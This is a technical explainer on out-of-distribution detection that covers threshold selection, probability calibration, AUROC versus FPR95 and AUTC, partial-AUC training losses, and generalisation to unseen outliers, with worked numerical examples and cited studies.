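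A detector trained with a pointwise loss still needs this step. Even if it estimates OOD probabilities perfectly, a threshold of 0.5 could flag 1% or 20% of ID inputs.

The 95% is also only an estimate. With 400 held-out images, as in the chest X-ray system, the false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends using a large held-out set and setting the threshold cautiously from confidence bounds, such as the binomial Clopper–Pearson bound. To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the developers would need a threshold that flags at most 12 of the 400 images, rather than 20.

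The held-out data must be separate from any data used to build the score. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a cough detector that rejects doubtful detections by their Mahalanobis distance from true coughs. A threshold of 39.5 gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.0% on the validation set but only 34.3% on the test set. The developers had fitted the distance to true coughs from the same validation set, so those coughs looked unusually close. On the test set, the average distance for true coughs was 44.7, which is above the threshold. The distance was still useful for ranking test detections, with an AUC of 0.86 for separating true from false ones.

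A retrained detector also needs a new threshold. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection From Semantic Similarity Scores* (2020), the scores of ID inputs shifted significantly from one training run to the next. The paper suggests training five times, comparing each input's score with the ID scores from the same run, and taking a majority vote across the runs.

A detector that ranks inputs well can still raise alarms late if its threshold is set by a poor rule. *OOD-RL-Bench* tests detectors on a simulated lunar lander that develops faults. One detector, which predicts the lander's next state, sets its threshold at the highest score on held-out normal data. When the fault changed the lander's dynamics, this detector had the best AUROC, 0.927, but took an average of 297 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm. A detector based on recent statistics had an AUROC of 0.899 and took only 27 steps.

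### Turning scores into probabilities

To get probabilities, developers can fit an increasing function from scores to labels on held-out data. Unlike the threshold, this requires OOD inputs as well as ID inputs. Platt scaling uses

P(OOD | s) = σ(as + b),

where σ is the logistic function, and chooses a and b to minimise cross-entropy. If a is positive, the function is strictly increasing and AUROC does not change. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that the same is true of FPR95, and that strictly increasing functions are the only ones that preserve AUROC for every pair of ID and OOD distributions.

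Platt scaling suits the pairwise logistic loss particularly well because the ideal scores for that loss are the log-odds divided by β, plus an arbitrary constant. Setting a = β and choosing the right b therefore converts these scores into exact probabilities.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function with the lowest squared error, without assuming a particular curve. It does this by averaging the labels of neighbouring inputs wherever they are in the wrong order. For detector B, the three ID inputs with score 0 stay at 0, and the three OOD inputs with score 1 stay at 1. The misordered pair, with scores 0.1 and 0.9, gets the average label, 0.5. This tie raises AUROC from 0.9375 to 0.969.

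That increase applies only to the data used for the fit. On new data, an ID input at 0.3 and an OOD input at 0.6 would both get 0.5 too, even though B had ranked them correctly. Developers can avoid such ties by ranking inputs with the original scores and using the isotonic values only as probabilities.

Both methods give probabilities that assume the same proportion of OOD inputs as in the held-out data. Suppose half the held-out inputs are OOD, and an input gets an OOD probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of inputs are OOD in use, the odds become 9 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.09, and the probability falls to about 8%. This correction doesn't change the ranking, but without it, most inputs given a high OOD probability could be ID.

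### Equal AUROC, different FPR95

A threshold corresponds to only one point on the ROC curve, so a good AUROC doesn't guarantee good performance at that threshold. Suppose two detectors, D and E, each rank 20 ID and 20 OOD inputs. D ranks 16 OOD inputs above every ID input and the other four below every ID input. E ranks all 20 OOD inputs above 16 of the ID inputs but below the other four. Each detector misorders 80 of the 400 ID-OOD pairs.

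| Detector | AUROC | OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted | ID inputs flagged when 95% of OOD inputs are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.8 | 20% | 100% |
| E | 0.8 | 100% | 20% |

The first percentage is FPR95 as used here, and the second is the other measure also called FPR95. D is better if false alarms must be rare, and E is better if missed OOD inputs must be rare.

*OOD-RL-Bench* uses the second measure and reports a similar result. The best detector for a stuck engine had an AUROC of 0.919 and falsely flagged 50.9% of normal scores when it caught 95% of anomalies. The best detector for changed dynamics had almost the same AUROC, 0.927, but falsely flagged only 17.0%. The stuck-engine detector had the higher AUPR, 0.941 compared with 0.883, which suggests that, like D, it was reliable at the top of its ranking but placed some anomalies near the bottom.

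### Training for part of the curve

Partial-AUC losses focus on the part of the ROC curve that a system will use. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) motivates them with an example of two scorers, where the one with the lower AUROC does better at false-positive rates between 10% and 20%.

To cover false-positive rates up to β, the loss compares every OOD input with only the highest-scoring share β of ID inputs:

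L = (1/mk) Σ_i Σ_{j≤k} φ(s(x_i) − s(z_[j])).

Here z_[j] is the ID input with the j-th highest score, m is the number of OOD inputs, and k is β times the number of ID inputs, rounded down. With β = 0.05, only the highest-scoring ID input counts for D and E. D orders 16 of its 20 pairs correctly and E orders none of them correctly, so this measure separates two detectors with equal AUROC. A two-way version also restricts the OOD inputs to those with the lowest scores.

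Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization*, explain why these losses are hard to minimise. The selected inputs change whenever the scores change, and choosing them makes the problem NP-hard. Their method uses the squared loss and extra variables, like the min-max form of full AUROC training, to turn the pairwise loss into a sum over single inputs. It also learns a cut-off for selecting ID inputs, so it doesn't need to sort them. This works because the sum of the k largest of several numbers v_j equals the minimum over t of

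kt + Σ_j max(0, v_j − t).

The computation per step then grows with the number of inputs in the batch instead of the number of pairs. One version of the method uses a smooth approximation of the selection, and the other is exact but needs more variables.

Focusing on a few inputs makes training noisier. With 256 ID inputs in a batch and β = 0.05, only 12 of them enter the loss, so one mislabelled input can have a large effect.

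Bougaham and Frénay (2025), in *Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications*, use a partial loss for anomaly detection in industry, medicine and cybersecurity. They begin with a pairwise squared hinge over all pairs, then keep only the highest-scoring normal inputs. They set the threshold at the lowest score of any training anomaly, so the detector catches all of them. On test data from six datasets, it caught an average of 92.5% of anomalies and falsely flagged 20.4% of normal inputs.

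The detector trained with the partial loss caught 4.3 points more anomalies than other methods but raised 12.2 points more false alarms. Lowering another detector's threshold would also increase both, so these figures don't show that the partial loss improved the ranking. Comparing the methods at the same false-alarm rate would show whether it did.

### AUTC and the gap between scores

Another response is to change the measure. In 2023, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), arguing that AUROC does not measure how well separated the ID and OOD scores are. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, includes AUTC in its description of evaluation metrics.

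To calculate AUTC, one rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and moves the threshold across that range. One curve shows the share of ID inputs flagged at each threshold, and another shows the share of OOD inputs accepted. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves, so lower is better. An ID input with score s is flagged at every threshold up to s, so the first area equals the mean ID score. The second equals one minus the mean OOD score. Therefore

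AUTC = ½(1 − g),

where g is the mean OOD score minus the mean ID score after rescaling.

| Detector | AUROC | AUTC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.9375 | 0.225 |
| C | 1 | 0.371 |

No score difference can exceed 1 after rescaling, so 1 − g is also the mean pairwise hinge loss with a margin of 1. AUTC is half of that loss, which is at least 1 − AUROC, so 1 − AUROC ≤ 2 × AUTC. A low AUTC therefore guarantees a good ranking, but the ranking can also be good when AUTC is high. C has the worst AUTC of the three because a single OOD score of 100 leaves the other scores close together after rescaling. Changing that score to 1 would reduce AUTC to zero without changing the order of any ID–OOD pair.

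*AUTC*, a documentation page for the OOD detection library pytorch-ood, gives an example of the same dependence on distance. The ID scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. AUTC is 0.165 when the OOD scores are between 2 and 3, and 0.045 when they are between 10 and 11. AUROC is 1 and FPR95 is 0 in both cases.

The wider gap is useful if scores drift after deployment. With a threshold midway between the groups, scores can shift by up to 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second before any are misclassified. But AUTC measures the gap relative to the range of scores, not to the likely drift, and stretching the scores can increase both the gap and the drift.

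### Learning the ranking and the probabilities

Developers who want both a good ranking and usable probabilities can train on a weighted sum,

L = (1 − w)L_point + wL_pair,

with w between 0 and 1. The pointwise part fixes the level of the scores, and the pairwise part adds pressure on their order. Vanhems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CAIRO*, object that such sums force a trade-off and don't guarantee correct probabilities.

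Whether minimising a weighted sum of a pointwise and a pairwise loss involves a trade-off depends on the losses. Cross-entropy and the pairwise logistic loss with β = 1 are both lowest when the scores equal the log-odds, so a sufficiently flexible model can minimise both at once. With β = 0.1, the pairwise loss is lowest when the scores are ten times as far apart, so the two losses conflict. Even with β = 1, they can conflict if the model cannot represent the log-odds.

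The alternative is to learn the ranking first and the probabilities afterwards. Menon and colleagues proposed this for two-class problems in 2012. CAIRO (Calibrate After Initial Rank Ordering) extends it to predicting real numbers, such as insurance losses, by training a network with a ranking loss and then applying isotonic regression to the scores.

Vanhems and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, isotonic regression on the first stage's scores recovers the expected outcome for each input if those scores rank inputs by expected outcome. The expected outcome is then a non-decreasing function of the score, and isotonic regression finds it because no other prediction has a lower expected squared error. If the first stage ranks inputs in the wrong order, no increasing function of the score can correct it.

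The CAIRO experiments are on real-valued regression, not OOD detection. On artificial data with extreme outliers in the target values, CAIRO with a pairwise logistic loss had a root mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.88 for the same network trained with squared error. With ordinary Gaussian noise, training with squared error did better, at 1.00 compared with 1.09. Some version of CAIRO had the lowest error on three of five real datasets, and a random forest was best or tied for best on the other two.

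The real datasets provide little evidence about ranking losses, because the network trained with squared error seems to have failed on some of them. On car fuel consumption, its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the true values, compared with 0.93 for CAIRO's pairwise version and 0.94 for the random forest.

The theorem carries over to detection, because with labels of 0 and 1 the expected outcome is η(x). CAIRO's resistance to extreme targets probably doesn't carry over, since those labels have no extreme values. For new inputs, CAIRO gives the same prediction to every score above the range of the calibration data. This is a drawback for detectors, because the most unusual inputs would all be tied.

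### A ranking against particular outliers

The posterior η(x) depends on the density of ID inputs at x relative to the density of the OOD training inputs there, so training on different outliers can change the ranking. Calibrating the detector or changing its loss doesn't change which OOD inputs it learned from.

Suppose ID inputs are single numbers drawn from a standard bell curve centred at 0, and the training outliers come from the same curve shifted to 2. The best ranking is by value, with higher numbers ranked as more likely OOD, and training with either cross-entropy or the pairwise logistic loss produces it. If the OOD inputs encountered after training are centred at −2 instead, this ranking is almost completely reversed. Training on outliers from both sides leads to a ranking by distance from 0.

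| Training outliers | Best score | AUROC, OOD inputs centred at 2 | AUROC, OOD inputs centred at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred at 2 | x | 0.921 | 0.079 |
| Half at 2, half at −2 | distance from 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |

The broader set of outliers costs 0.066 on the familiar side and prevents the failure on the other.

Detectors that use no outliers also have to make an assumption. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that ranking inputs by how improbable they are under the ID distribution is equivalent to separating ID inputs from uniform noise. In the bell-curve example, this also ranks inputs by distance from 0. Uniform noise is a poor stand-in for photographs of unfamiliar objects, which may be why these detectors often do badly on such photographs.

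### Evidence from Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues tested how well a network trained with some outliers detects others. They trained an image network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "OOD" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble cups. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the in-distribution classes.

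Another experiment compared Outlier Exposure with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, using outliers from Tiny ImageNet and averaging over three runs. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most OOD datasets but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from the training outliers.

The classifier's accuracy also fell by more than 10% on images of familiar classes that came from other sources or had added noise and blur. A hospital that wants its classifier to handle images from a new scanner would be worse off, even if the detector improved. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to training the network to be uncertain over a broad range of images. Because the drop comes from changing the classifier, a separate detection head trained on frozen features, like Mole-PAIR's, would avoid it with either a pointwise or a pairwise loss.

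They argue more broadly that most detectors measure the wrong thing, and their experiment with dogs and cats also supports this. Softmax and energy scores, for example, measure whether a classifier is unsure which ID class to choose. ImageNet photographs that show several objects make a classifier uncertain even though they are ID. When they restricted the ID test images to such photographs, AUROC against images of new classes was only about 0.6. Striped textures caused the opposite error, because classifiers were as confident about them as about ID images.

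This is a strong objection to post-hoc scores, but it applies less directly to a detector trained to separate ID inputs from outliers. Such a detector estimates whether an input is OOD, though only relative to the outliers it was trained on. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class for "anything else" is the most natural remedy if its examples represent the OOD inputs that will occur. They consider that condition unrealistic in many settings, such as autonomous driving, where each unexpected input is different.

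### Pairwise training and new kinds of OOD input

A detector trained with a ranking loss might still generalise better or worse than one trained with a pointwise loss on the same outliers. *Deep Weakly-supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) argues that optimising AUROC directly is less effective for anomaly detection, because labelled anomalies are few and new anomalies can be completely different from them. Both problems also affect pointwise training, so the argument doesn't favour either kind of loss.

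The experiments don't establish whether pairwise or pointwise losses work better on kinds of unfamiliar inputs not seen in training. Mole-PAIR's test molecules came from the same OOD groups as its training molecules, and in the *OpenAUC* bird experiment only the pairwise detector was trained on artificial unknowns.

No one appears to have published a test that trains the same detector on the same outliers, once with a pointwise loss and once with a pairwise loss, and then measures AUROC on kinds of OOD input left out of training. When two losses share a best scorer, as balanced squared error and the pairwise squared loss often do, theory predicts no difference in AUROC. If training reaches that scorer with both losses, the two detectors also rank new kinds of input identically.
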